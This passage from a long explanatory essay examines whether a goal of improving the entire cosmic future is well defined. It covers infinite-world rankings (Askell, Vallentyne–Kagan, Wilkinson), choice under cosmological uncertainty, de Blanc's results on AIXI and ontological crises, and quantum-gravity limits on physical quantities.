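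Bostrom's discussion of *hyperreal numbers* illustrates what a complete ranking would require. The hyperreals include infinite numbers of different sizes, so an endless life worth 2 a day can have a larger total than an endless life worth 1 a day. But comparing every pair of sequences requires choosing an *ultrafilter*, which determines whether each infinite set of positions counts as "almost all" of them. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is greater than 0, 1, 0, 1, … if the odd positions count as almost all, and smaller if the even positions do. Nothing in the two worlds favours either choice, so a goal that relied on such a choice would fail the test of arbitrary choices. Tarsney and Wilkinson reject such rankings for a similar reason, since the rankings would need infinitely many separate verdicts that no principle explains.

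### Askell's four worlds

An incomplete ranking could still be useful if it covered the choices that people actually face. But Askell argues that most infinite worlds are incomparable, which means that neither is at least as good as the other. Her argument uses four assumptions:

- A world is better if it contains the same people, some of them are better off and nobody is worse off.
- "At least as good as" is transitive.
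- For any two worlds, there are two others that look exactly the same but in which people have exchanged places.
- If one world is at least as good as another, the same holds for any pair that looks exactly like them.

Consider a world called Bright, in which nine people in ten are happy, and a world called Dim, in which one in ten is happy. Both are infinite, and nobody exists in both.

| World | Share of people who are happy | Inhabitants |
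|---|---|---|
| Bright | nine in ten | group A |
| Dim | one in ten | group B |
| Bright copy | nine in ten | group B |
| Dim copy | one in ten | group A |

Suppose that Bright is at least as good as Dim. The Bright copy must then be at least as good as the Dim copy. Dim has infinitely many happy people, enough to fill every happy place in the Bright copy with some left over. We can therefore arrange group B so that everyone who is happy in the Bright copy is also happy in Dim, and some people are happy only in Dim. By the first assumption, Dim is better than the Bright copy. We can arrange group A in the same way, so that the Dim copy is better than Bright. The result is a circle:

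Bright ≥ Dim > Bright copy ≥ Dim copy > Bright.

Bright would have to be better than itself, so it can't be at least as good as Dim. A similar arrangement also rules out Dim being at least as good as Bright. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, even though one has nine times the proportion of happy people. Askell extends the argument to worlds that share some or all of their people.

Askell thinks that giving up any of the four assumptions would have major drawbacks, and that widespread incomparability creates serious puzzles for both consequentialist and non-consequentialist ethics. Her argument requires that infinitely many people be better off in each world than in the other, so it doesn't apply to acts with finitely many effects. If acts have endless effects on who exists, a goal that satisfies her assumptions will often not rank them at all.

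### Adding over expanding regions

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed adding up value in an order based on where and when it occurs. In Bostrom's simplified version of their rule, one compares two worlds within a bounded region and then expands the region. One world is better if, whatever the starting region, it contains more value than the other once the region is large enough, and still does however much further the region grows.

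This rule can compare the immortal's two possible lives. The totals for the first and second life are 3 and 4 after one day, 5 and 4 after two days, and 8 and 8 after three days. After that, the first life's total is always higher. Even if the immortal has no first day, the first life contains more value in every stretch of four days or longer.

Wilkinson applies the same idea to space and time together. In the first world, infinitely many happy lives occur in a row across space at a single time. In the second, such a row occurs at every time step after that, forever. We can compare the worlds by counting the lives within a distance r of some starting point in space and time. If we start in the first world's row and r is 10 steps, we count 21 lives in the first world and 148 in the second. As r increases, the first count grows in proportion to r and the second in proportion to r², so the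 second world is better from any starting point.

A drawback of the rule is that its rankings depend on where people are. In Bostrom's version of Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, two of every three rooms contain a happy guest. The guests can change rooms so that only one in three contains a happy guest. The rule then ranks the hotel lower than before, even though nobody has arrived, left or become less happy. Bostrom notes that this conflicts with classical utilitarianism, although some theories might accept it as a peculiarity of infinite worlds.

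Askell describes a harder case. In one world, three out of four people on every island are happy, and in the other, three out of four are sad. The same people exist in both worlds but live in different places in each. Infinitely many of them are happier in the second world, and nobody is less happy. The expanding-region rule still ranks the first world higher.

| Comparison | Sum of differences | Expanding regions | Average value |
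|---|---|---|---|
| Saving one more life | better | better | tie |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, … against 4, 0, 4, 0, … | no ranking | first is better | first is better |
| The hotel before and after the swap | tie, if the locations are guests | better before | better before |

### What relativity changes

Wilkinson's rule depends on distances in space and time, but observers moving relative to one another disagree about such distances. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a civilisation on the planet Erid will last for ever, and all its people have equally happy lives. If you visit, your spacecraft sets the planet drifting slightly, but nobody's life gets better or worse.

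Suppose that one person is born each year by Erid's own clocks, and that your visit sets the planet moving at a tenth of the speed of light. We measure distance from the time and place of your visit, counting a light year as equal to a year. Within a distance of 1,000 years, there are 1,000 births if Erid stays still but only 990 if it moves, because births on the moving planet are further away in space and, for an observer at rest, happen later. The gap grows as the region expands, so the visit appears to make the world worse. For an observer moving with the drifting planet, the undisturbed planet is the one moving, so the two numbers are reversed.

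If the rule required every observer to agree, it couldn't rank even these two worlds. Wilkinson therefore considers a quantity that is the same for all observers in flat spacetime, the *spacetime interval*:

s² = x² − t²,

where x is the distance between two events in light years and t is the time between them in years. The birth in year n has s² = −n² whether Erid moves or not. If we count events in order of the size of s², the births match and the two worlds tie, as they should.

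But s² is close to zero for any event that light from the starting point could only just reach, however distant. A region defined by a limit on s² therefore extends infinitely far along the paths of light and can contain infinitely many lives.

Wilkinson's repair is to choose a starting point in the agent's past and ignore everything that the agent can't affect. Suppose that the starting point is T years before the decision, at the same place. Anything the agent can influence at distance x happens at least T + x years after the starting point, so

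t² − x² ≥ (T + x)² − x² = T² + 2Tx.

If we count only events for which t² − x² is at most R, the ones we can affect lie within a distance of (R − T²)/(2T), which is 500 light years for T = 10 and R = 10,100. The part of each region that we can affect is therefore finite. Wilkinson assumes that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of value, since every experience takes up some space and time.

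One world now counts as better than another if at least one starting point gives a sum of differences that is finite and stays positive as the region grows, and no starting point gives a sum that is finite and stays negative. This simple version sometimes gives an intransitive ranking, which a more complicated version avoids. In curved spacetime, the formula for s² no longer holds over large distances, so the rule has to use the intervals that general relativity defines. Wilkinson expects the rule to work in most realistic spacetimes, including expanding ones and de Sitter space, but gives no general proof. The earlier drawback also remains, because people's positions still matter.

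### Comparison with a cosmologist's cutoff

An expanding region works much like a cutoff measure. Wilkinson's boundary especially resembles that of the proper time measure, since both include events up to a given clock time after a start. Unlike a cutoff measure, the expanding-region rule gives no ranking when different starting points lead to opposite results.

How much the boundary matters depends on how fast the contents grow. In Wilkinson's world with a row of lives at every time step, the outermost one-step layer contains about 2 per cent of all lives counted so far when the radius is 100 steps, and this share shrinks towards zero as the radius grows. In the doubling example used earlier for eternal inflation, the share stays at about half.

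When each life in that example had a hardship followed by a larger benefit, a time cutoff ranked the world below an empty one. An expanding-region rule would do the same if it counted each hardship and benefit when it occurs. If it counted the value of a whole life at the person's birth, it would rank the world above an empty one. Wilkinson's framework allows both ways of locating value, so a goal that uses the rule passes the test of arbitrary choices only if the future doesn't contain this kind of exponential growth.

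### Whether anyone can change the overall pattern

In *Every History*, Knutzen argues that a problem would remain even if one of these rules worked. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, with random variations, every finite history the laws of physics allow probably happens somewhere. In some distant region, a near-copy of Gavrilo Princip decides not to shoot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and the First World War never happens.

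Suppose you could easily help someone called Ayumi. Elsewhere, copies of you face the same choice about copies of her, and two-thirds of them help. The laws of physics explain that proportion, and your choice doesn't alter it. On this view, you can change what happens locally but not the moral quality of the world as a whole. Your choice only determines what kind of history you are in. Knutzen adds that the argument doesn't require every possible history to occur, because you still couldn't change the pattern if only 95 per cent of them did.

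The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Humanity dies out early in some histories and lasts for billions of years in others. Knutzen asks why someone who takes the point of view of the whole universe should care which of these histories is ours.

One reply is that the argument treats a world's value as depending only on how many histories of each kind it contains. That comes close to assuming unrestricted anonymity, which conflicts with weak Pareto. The sum of differences ranks the world in which you help higher, because this particular Ayumi gains and nobody else loses. Knutzen grants that some rule of this kind may give the right verdict, but doubts that it explains why an impartial observer would care. But an observer who cares equally about everyone cares about this Ayumi too, without any special concern for your part of the universe. The argument works better against a goal that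 depends only on which kinds of history exist, or in what proportions. All available acts then tie, so the goal gives no reason to choose one over another.

Knutzen proposes aiming for value "around here", which could mean the entire affectable region. He also points to reasons for action that don't depend on improving the world. A father who learns that copies of his daughter exist elsewhere still comforts her when she cries, and Ayumi may be owed help simply as a person. Consequentialists could also adopt a local point of view, so Knutzen presents the argument as a strong challenge to the impersonal form of their theory rather than a refutation.

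Your choice might also matter more widely if your copies tend to decide as you do. According to evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for, helping Ayumi is good partly because it indicates that infinitely many others are helping too. But helping leaves each of them slightly worse off, so the comparison now includes infinitely many gains and losses, and the sum of differences gives no ranking. An expanding-region rule could still favour helping if the gains outweigh the losses in every sufficiently large region.

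## Choosing under uncertainty about whether the future is finite

An agent that wants to improve the entire cosmic future doesn't know which cosmology is true. It might assign most of its probability to a cosmological constant, some to dark energy that fades away, and a little to physics nobody has thought of yet. Each of its options therefore has several possible outcomes with different probabilities, and even a tiny chance of an infinite or undefined total value makes the expected total value infinite or undefined.

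### A rule for prospects

Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid this by extending the sum of differences from outcomes to prospects. Take a location and an amount of value v. Find the probability that the location has that value under prospect P, subtract the probability that it does under prospect Q, and multiply the difference by v. P is better than Q if these terms, over all values and all locations, satisfy

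Σ v × [P(location has v) − Q(location has v)] > 0.

As before, the sum must come out the same in every order, though it may be +∞, and a location that doesn't exist counts as 0. The two prospects are equally good if the sum is zero. In this example, each prospect has two equally likely outcomes:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
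| P, second outcome | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Q, first outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Q, second outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

Location 1 is certain to have value 2 under P but has it with probability 1/2 under Q, so it contributes 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. Location 2 contributes 1 and location 3 contributes −1. Every later location has value 1 with probability 1/2 under both prospects, so it contributes 0. The sum is 1, so P is better, even though both prospects have an infinite expected total.

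The choice may still affect those later locations. Suppose they have value under P only if a fair coin lands heads, and under Q only if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the choice then determines whether infinitely many locations have any value. But each location is equally likely to have value under P and Q, so the agent can ignore them all.

Random fluctuations in empty space are a similar case. Raising your hand may change which Boltzmann brains appear, but you have no evidence about how, so you assign the same probability to a given brain appearing at a given place and time whether you raise your hand or not. The rule cancels these equal probabilities place by place before summing, so an act with a known advantage now stays better despite its endless unknown effects.

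The probabilities must be exactly equal, because if one act raised the expected value at every later place by even 10^(−100), the sum would be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it hard to see how our evidence could favour one ordinary act in this way. However, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out an exception in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*. An act that might trigger vacuum decay would change the odds of all later fluctuations, so whether it was good or bad could depend on whether Boltzmann brains have good or bad experiences.

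### Where the rule gives no ranking

Other acts might also change the odds at infinitely many places. If future technology could create universes or run endless computations, preventing human extinction this century would make infinitely many lives slightly more likely. Suppose all those lives would be good, each worth 1, and an act raises the chance that they exist from 50 to 51 per cent. Each life then adds 0.01 in expected value, and the sum is +∞ in any order.

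The rule can cover some further cases if we change the baseline from which we measure value. Suppose that an infinite population has a 10 per cent chance of existing whatever anyone does. An act raises the chance that everyone's life has a value of 2 from 5 to 5.1 per cent, and lowers the chance that everyone's life has a value of 1 from 5 to 4.9 per cent. With a baseline of 0, each location contributes +0.002 and −0.001, and infinitely many such terms have no definite sum, although the act is plainly an improvement. With a baseline of 1, the negative terms disappear and the sum is +∞.

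No baseline helps if the population would contain infinitely many good lives worth 1 and infinitely many bad ones worth −1. Raising the population's chance of existing from 50 to 51 per cent changes the expected value from each life by 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and so on, and these changes have no definite sum. It is also intuitively unclear whether such a population should exist.

An act might instead affect which values govern an infinite society, and therefore which of the previous section's two distributions the society has: 2, 6, 2, 6, … or the more equal 3, 4, 3, 4, …. If an act makes the first 1 percentage point more likely and the second 1 percentage point less likely, the expected values change by −0.01, +0.02, −0.01, +0.02, …, and the rule again gives no ranking.

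Choosing what to eat for breakfast probably has no such effects, but campaigning for better institutions or reducing the risk of extinction might. The rule is therefore most likely to fail on the choices that matter most for the long run. Tarsney and Wilkinson think widespread failure would be a good reason to abandon risk-neutral total value, but they still lean towards keeping it, in the hope that someone will find a stronger rule.

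The answer can also depend on what the locations are. Suppose an infinite future would contain infinitely many humans with good lives and infinitely many animals with bad ones. If each location is a particular creature, making that future more likely helps infinitely many creatures and harms infinitely many others. If the locations are instead positions in spacetime, each might be equally likely to hold a human life worth 3 or an animal life worth −1. Each position would then have an expected value of 1, so making this future more likely would improve the prospects of every position.

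### Better for everyone but worse in every outcome

This last calculation adds up the possibilities at each location before comparing locations. Bostrom, Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham have each described a method of this kind. This approach ranks many more prospects, but in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) constructs a case in which following it would make the world worse for certain.

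In this example, an endless line of people can adopt a new energy source. It greatly benefits one group, but its pollution harms everyone after them, though the harm per person shrinks with each later group. Nobody knows which group will benefit.

| Probability | First person | Next 2, each | Next 4, each | Next 8, each | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
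| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | −∞ |
| Expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … | 2 |

In every outcome, each group after the lucky one loses 1 in total, so the losses add up without limit and the energy source makes the world infinitely worse. Yet everyone's expected value rises, and the expected gains across all people sum to 1 + 2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + … = 2.

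In a finite world, a change that improves every location's expected value can't make every outcome worse. In an infinite world it can, so an agent must decide whether improving each location's expected value matters more than avoiding a worse outcome. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule gives no ranking here, because the positive terms sum to infinity and the negative terms sum to negative infinity.

Wilkinson gives priority to outcomes, because a decision theory should help agents bring about what they ultimately care about. He also argues that the location-by-location method can lead to a different choice when each outcome is replaced by an equally good one. In the top row, the first person's gain of 2 exactly offsets the losses of the next six people, so giving all seven of them 0 instead would be equally good by the sum of differences. If we do the same in every row, nobody's expected value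 is above zero, and by the location-by-location method we should now reject the energy source.

Wilkinson proposes adding up the differences within each outcome and then averaging over outcomes. He acknowledges that some people may find it worse to recommend something that lowers every individual's prospects. Giving up total utilitarianism wouldn't necessarily avoid the choice, because Hong and Russell (2024) show in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that the conflict also arises for many other ways of combining people's interests and for many decision theories other than expected value.

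### Why infinite stakes swamp finite ones

When a risk-neutral rule does rank prospects with infinite effects, finite effects no longer affect the ranking. Suppose one option is certain to produce 10^87 good lives, roughly what the limit on computation might allow under a cosmological constant. Another raises the chance of infinitely many good lives by 10^(−100). If each life is worth 1, the first n possible lives add n × 10^(−100) to the second option's expected value. This exceeds 10^87 once n is above 10^187, and it keeps growing without limit as n increases. The second option is therefore infinitely better, and it would still be if the probability were a trillion times smaller.

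Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that any theory similar in spirit to risk-neutral total value should give infinite effects absolute priority over finite ones. They add that this strengthens the case for caring about the far future, where almost all infinite effects would lie. But an agent that followed such a theory would sacrifice any finite number of lives for even a tiny increase in the probability of an endless good future.

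Sandberg and Manheim question whether an agent should be risk-neutral when it is uncertain whether the future is finite. A person might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 per cent chance of $200, but someone who expects many similar choices has a good reason to gamble each time, because the wins and losses average out. There is only one question of which laws of physics hold, so wins and losses can't average out in this case. This removes one common argument for risk neutrality, though an agent could still be risk-neutral for other reasons.

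### Finite outcomes without a finite expectation

An expected value can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n if that happens on toss n. Each n has probability 1/2^n, so it contributes 1 to the expected value, and the sum is infinite. The game's expected value is therefore greater than any prize it can pay. The Pasadena game from the first section has no definite expected value.

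A smooth and symmetric distribution can have the same defect. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, uses the example of the Agnesi game, in which the probability density of each value v is

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)).

Because the curve is symmetric about 0, the average over values between −A and A is 0, however large A gets. If we count values between −A and 2A instead, the average approaches (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, as A grows without limit. As with infinite populations, the answer depends on the shape of the cutoff.

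Any chance of playing such a game makes the expected value of the whole prospect undefined. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future gives us such a chance. In his model, life spreads into clusters that lose contact as space expands, so no single disaster can reach them all. Clusters found new clusters at least as fast as existing ones die out. The total value, which may be positive or negative, is proportional to how many clusters there are and how long they last. In a simplified version, a total more than a hundred times as large is only about ten times less likely, so larger futures contribute ever more to both the positive and negative parts of the expectation.

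Under a cosmological constant, the expansion that isolates these clusters also limits their number, so the model needs either different physics or a way to make new universes. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that endless growth is impossible, and that any probability above zero is enough.

If Wilkinson is right, ordinary expected value theory doesn't imply that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices when they lead to identical prospects. It also doesn't imply that we should save a life when doing so adds the same amount of value to every possible outcome. These simple cases require a rule that compares differences instead of averages. Wilkinson finds that several existing proposals can't handle his model of the future, but a strong enough extension of expected value theory can.

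### Agents that consider every computable world

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that the problem is unavoidable for a broad class of idealised agents. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical artificial agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. In de Blanc's version, the agent gives each such environment a probability above zero, and its utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If a program can find perceptions whose utility exceeds any given number, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

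The proof works because utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. The number 10^(10^(10^10)) takes under 20 characters to write, so a fairly short program can describe an environment that delivers that much utility. The environment's prior probability is small, but far larger than one divided by that number.

De Blanc lists all programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. For each program that outputs a number, there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least that much utility. A computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these environments can shrink, but no computable function stays above B(n) forever. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, so the sum that defines expected utility can't settle on a finite number.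 Further observation doesn't help, because some of these environments will always match whatever the agent has seen.

If utility is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), found in a similar setting that a computable utility function has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded.

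The theorem requires utility to depend only on the agent's own perceptions, so it doesn't directly cover a goal about other people's lives. De Blanc compares this requirement to caring about your perception of your family and not about your family, but thinks the argument might extend to other goals. The agent could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by considering fewer environments or by having a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

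It can be unclear whether such an agent even expects its future to end. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite part of its history, so its probabilities for what comes next can sum to less than one. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat it as complete ignorance about what comes next.

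### The case that attainable value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim argue that none of these infinities need affect decisions unless current physics is wrong in specific ways. Their argument has five steps:

- **Space.** Accelerating expansion allows us to reach only a finite amount of matter.
- **Time.** Protons will decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving isolated particles. After that, nothing we do now will predictably affect what happens.
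- **Information.** A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information, about 8 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe.
- **Valuing.** A value matters to a decision only if some physical being or machine can compare it with others. Finitely many possible states allow only finitely many such comparisons.
- **Probability.** An agent can ignore a probability so small that no possible evidence could ever convince it that the event had happened.

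The fourth step must address the claim that one good is infinitely better than another. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent such a preference if the supply of each good is finite. Suppose someone prefers any amount of A to any amount of B, and any amount of B to any amount of C, and that at most M units of each can exist. They give C a weight of 1, B a weight of M + 1 and A a weight of M² + 1. The weight for A is too small, because if M is 10, ten units of B score 110 while one unit of A scores only 101. A weight of (M + 1)² for A corrects the mistake, so their conclusion stands.

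For the fifth step, Sandberg and Manheim imagine someone who gives a probability of 10^(−100) to receiving $100 billion. A bank statement wouldn't convince this person, because it would be far more likely to be forged. Newspaper reports and the word of everyone the person knows wouldn't be enough either. Sandberg and Manheim suggest that no possible evidence can favour a claim by odds of more than about e^(10^123) to 1, where e^(10^123) is the number of quantum states of the visible universe. They therefore consider a probability meaningless for decisions if it is too small for even evidence that strong to overcome.

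This is a good argument that value is finite if dark energy is a cosmological constant and nobody can create new universes, but a weaker one if dark energy fades. Sandberg and Manheim wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence for or against changing dark energy, but survey data now favour changing dark energy at about 3σ. They also argued that an endless future would require matter to last and temperatures to keep falling, and they thought it improbable that all these conditions hold. They added that new physics has tended to impose stricter limits, as relativity and quantum mechanics did.

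Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that even improbable conditions are enough to make an expected total infinite. A commenter in *The upper limit of value*, a discussion of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a chance of more than 0.1 per cent that physics is mistaken in a way that allows infinities. Even people who ignore extremely small probabilities wouldn't usually ignore one in a thousand. That chance is also far above Sandberg and Manheim's own minimum, so their fifth step doesn't exclude it.

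### Moving a tiny credence

A well-posed goal must not reverse its ranking when the assumed physics changes slightly. For an uncertain agent, this change can be a small shift in credence from one cosmology to another.

Suppose one option produces a million units of value now, and another raises the chance that civilisation survives by one in a billion. If the agent is certain that the future is finite and that survival is worth 10^12 units, the second option is worth 1,000 units, and the first is a thousand times better. If the agent instead gives a credence of 10^(−50) to a cosmology in which a surviving civilisation produces good lives for ever, the second option becomes infinitely better, although no experiment could distinguish that credence from zero.

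A reasonable agent might never give an endless future a credence of exactly zero, and so never make this jump, but it can still face a similar reversal between two cosmologies that both allow an endless future. Suppose that plan A gives a one-in-a-million chance of endless good lives if cosmology X is true, and plan B gives the same chance if cosmology Y is true. Each plan achieves nothing in the other cosmology. If the same locations could exist in both cosmologies, each location contributes to A's advantage over B an amount proportional to the agent's credence in X minus its credence in Y.

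| Credence in X | Credence in Y | Endless lives at stake | 10^87 lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 + 10^(−30) | 0.01 | A is infinitely better | A is better by one part in 10^28 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 + 10^(−30) | B is infinitely better | B is better by one part in 10^28 |

With finite stakes, a tiny shift in credence between X and Y reverses the ranking of two plans only when they are almost equally good, which is harmless. With infinite stakes, the same shift reverses an infinite difference between the plans, so the goal fails the third test. X and Y could be two forms of dark energy that no survey can tell apart, and no evidence determines a credence to 30 decimal places.

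If the people who might live in X are different from those who might live in Y, the two plans bring infinitely many gains to different locations. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule then doesn't rank the plans, whatever the agent's credences.

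## Whether a goal's terms survive a change of physical theory

The cosmologies considered so far differ on how long the universe lasts and how much it contains, but they all describe it in terms of places, years and living beings. A later theory might not include some of these. Tegmark imagines a machine that is built to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven and then learns that there are no souls. A goal that refers to years or volumes could fail in a similar way if space and time turn out not to be fundamental.

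### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent's utility function may refer to the states of one model when the agent comes to believe a better model with different states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its classical model defines by the motion of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

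An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own perceptions, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change the outside world. A goal over the entire cosmic future can't take this form, because no agent will perceive most of that future.

De Blanc treats each model as a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes probabilistically, and the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the resulting state. A translation φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the old model's states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A second translation, ψ, goes from the old states to the new ones.

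A good translation preserves behaviour. One can predict the result of an action directly in the new model. One can also translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and the same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict the same observations. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new tables of transition probabilities for an action, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of observation probabilities. The best φ and ψ minimise

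Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sums run over all actions. D measures how badly the second table approximates the first. For each state, it adds up p ln(p/q) over all possible results, where p is a result's probability in the first table and q its probability in the second. It is zero when the tables agree exactly. The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each observation term, which generally makes the multiplication impossible, so this version follows the paper's text.

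Suppose an agent's old model contains a lamp that is either on or off. A switch changes one state into the other, and the goal assigns 1 to "on" and 0 to "off". The new model has no lamp, only a circuit with two states, A and B, which the switch also exchanges. Translating A as "on" and B as "off" predicts the effect of the switch perfectly, but so does the reverse, so only observations can decide between them. In the old model, the agent sees light with probability x when the lamp is on and 1 − x when it is off, and the new model gives the same probabilities for A and B respectively.

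| Probability x of seeing light | Mismatch if A means "on" | Mismatch if A means "off" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | infinite |
| 90 per cent | 0 | 7.0 |
| 51 per cent | 0 | 0.003 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the observations carry no information. Both translations are perfect, and they give the agent opposite goals. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore how the states are labelled, so there is no other basis for choosing between them.

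When x is close to 50 per cent, the best translation is unique but unstable. Suppose x is 50.1 per cent in both models, and a small revision of the new model swaps the probabilities of seeing light in A and B. "On" now translates to B, so the agent works to bring about the state it had been trying to prevent. The translated goal therefore fails the third test for a well-posed goal, even though the revision changes each probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

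De Blanc tried the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. A program that improved random guesses step by step got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end and split the middle place about evenly between two old ones, so the goal was still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

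The method works less well for goals that maximize a total. A translated utility is an average of old utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If an agent wants as many good lives as possible and its old model has room for at most 10 billion, then no outcome in a larger universe can have a translated utility above 10 billion, even one with a trillion good lives.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths. A theory of quantum gravity may not have time steps at all.

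### Dates without an outside clock

Physicists have no complete theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, but their attempts to find one already cast doubt on some ordinary terms. In general relativity, dates are labels, like the grid lines on a map, and changing the labels changes nothing physical. The volume of space "in a given year" therefore has no unique value, as in the measure problem.

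Quantum mechanics adds another difficulty in a closed universe, where space is finite but has no edge. Such a universe has nothing outside it to serve as a standard clock. Only quantities that stay the same when all dates shift together have physical meaning, and "the strength of the electric field at date t" doesn't qualify. The field added up over all of history would qualify, but Edward Witten (2026) notes in *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett* that measuring it would take a long time.

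In 2022 Chandrasekaran, Longo, Penington and Witten proposed including an observer with a clock in the description of de Sitter space. "The strength of the field when the clock reads noon" is then a meaningful quantity, because shifting everything by an hour, including the clock, does not change the relation between the field and the clock.

The proposal also leads to a definition of entropy for the region an observer can see. This entropy agrees with the formula based on the horizon's area except for an unknown additive constant c, which leaves an unknown factor of e^c in the number of states. The definition can therefore compare the entropies of two states, but it doesn't confirm the assumption in arguments for recurrence that the total number of states is finite.

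Some physicists object that adding an observer is artificial. Witten replies that any theory rich enough to describe people already contains observers, and that he is only selecting the states that contain one. Geng (2026), in *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers*, describes how to do without a special observer by using the uneven distribution of galaxies as both measuring rods and a clock. Positions need a similar reference, and *De Sitter quantum gravity and the emergence of local algebras* (2024) uses a quantum state to provide one.

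On this view, "the year 10^20" has to refer to what some physical clock will read. This causes no problem as long as good clocks exist and agree. But if no clock survives from one Boltzmann brain to the next, it is unclear what it means for e^(10^66) years to pass between them. It may even be unclear whether there were two brains or one, which would undermine the claim that an endless future contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

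### Exact quantities in de Sitter space

Physicists usually assume that some measurable quantities, such as the strength of an electron's magnetism, have exact values that better experiments would approach without limit. Witten argued in *Quantum Gravity In De Sitter Space* (2001) that there may be no such quantities for observers in de Sitter space. A finite number of quantum states would limit how complex any apparatus can be, and accelerating expansion limits how long an experiment can run before its energy runs out.

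Witten could find only one kind of quantity that might be exact, which relates the whole universe in the infinite past to the whole universe in the infinite future. He called these quantities *meta-observables* because any inhabitant reaches only one point of the infinite future and so can't measure them.

Banks (2024), in *"Observables" in de Sitter Quantum Gravity*, concludes that the energy of an object inside the horizon isn't exactly conserved and is an approximate property of long-lived states. A goal stated in terms of energy would therefore be no more exact than one stated in terms of people.

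A goal doesn't have to concern measurable things, since people can care about descendants they will never meet. But the exact quantities are the wrong kind for such a goal, because a meta-observable compares the beginning with the end and doesn't directly count the lives in between.

### Closed universes with a single state

Since about 2020, several arguments have suggested that a closed universe has only one quantum state. Most systems have many. The quantum counterpart of a row of n coins, for example, has 2^n independent states, one for each way the coins can lie. If the universe has only one state, nothing about it could have been different. *Boundary conditions and Hilbert spaces in no-roll quantum cosmology* (2026) notes that the probability of a transition between any two configurations would then be one, so comparing such probabilities would be pointless. A goal defined over exact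 quantum states of the universe would rank all acts as equal.

The simplest argument that a closed universe has only one state uses the *holographic principle*, a conjecture that the area of a region's boundary limits how many states the region can have. A closed universe has no boundary, so the area and the entropy are zero, and the number of states is e^0 = 1. *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state* (Harlow, 2026) describes this argument as the least precise. The much larger entropy of de Sitter space quoted earlier belongs to the region that one observer can see, whose boundary is the horizon.

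*Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) reviews more careful arguments. One uses the *overlap* of two states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if an experiment can always tell them apart. For any two states, the overlaps of each with itself and with the other form a two-by-two table.

| | Two different states | One state listed twice |
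|---|---|---|
| First row of overlaps | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second row of overlaps | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Square of the diagonal's sum | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the squares of all entries | 2 | 4 |

The last two numbers are equal only if the list contains a single state. For a closed universe, physicists can calculate both by summing over possible shapes of spacetime, including wormholes that connect separate universes. Both sums include the same shapes, so the numbers are equal however many states one tries to list.

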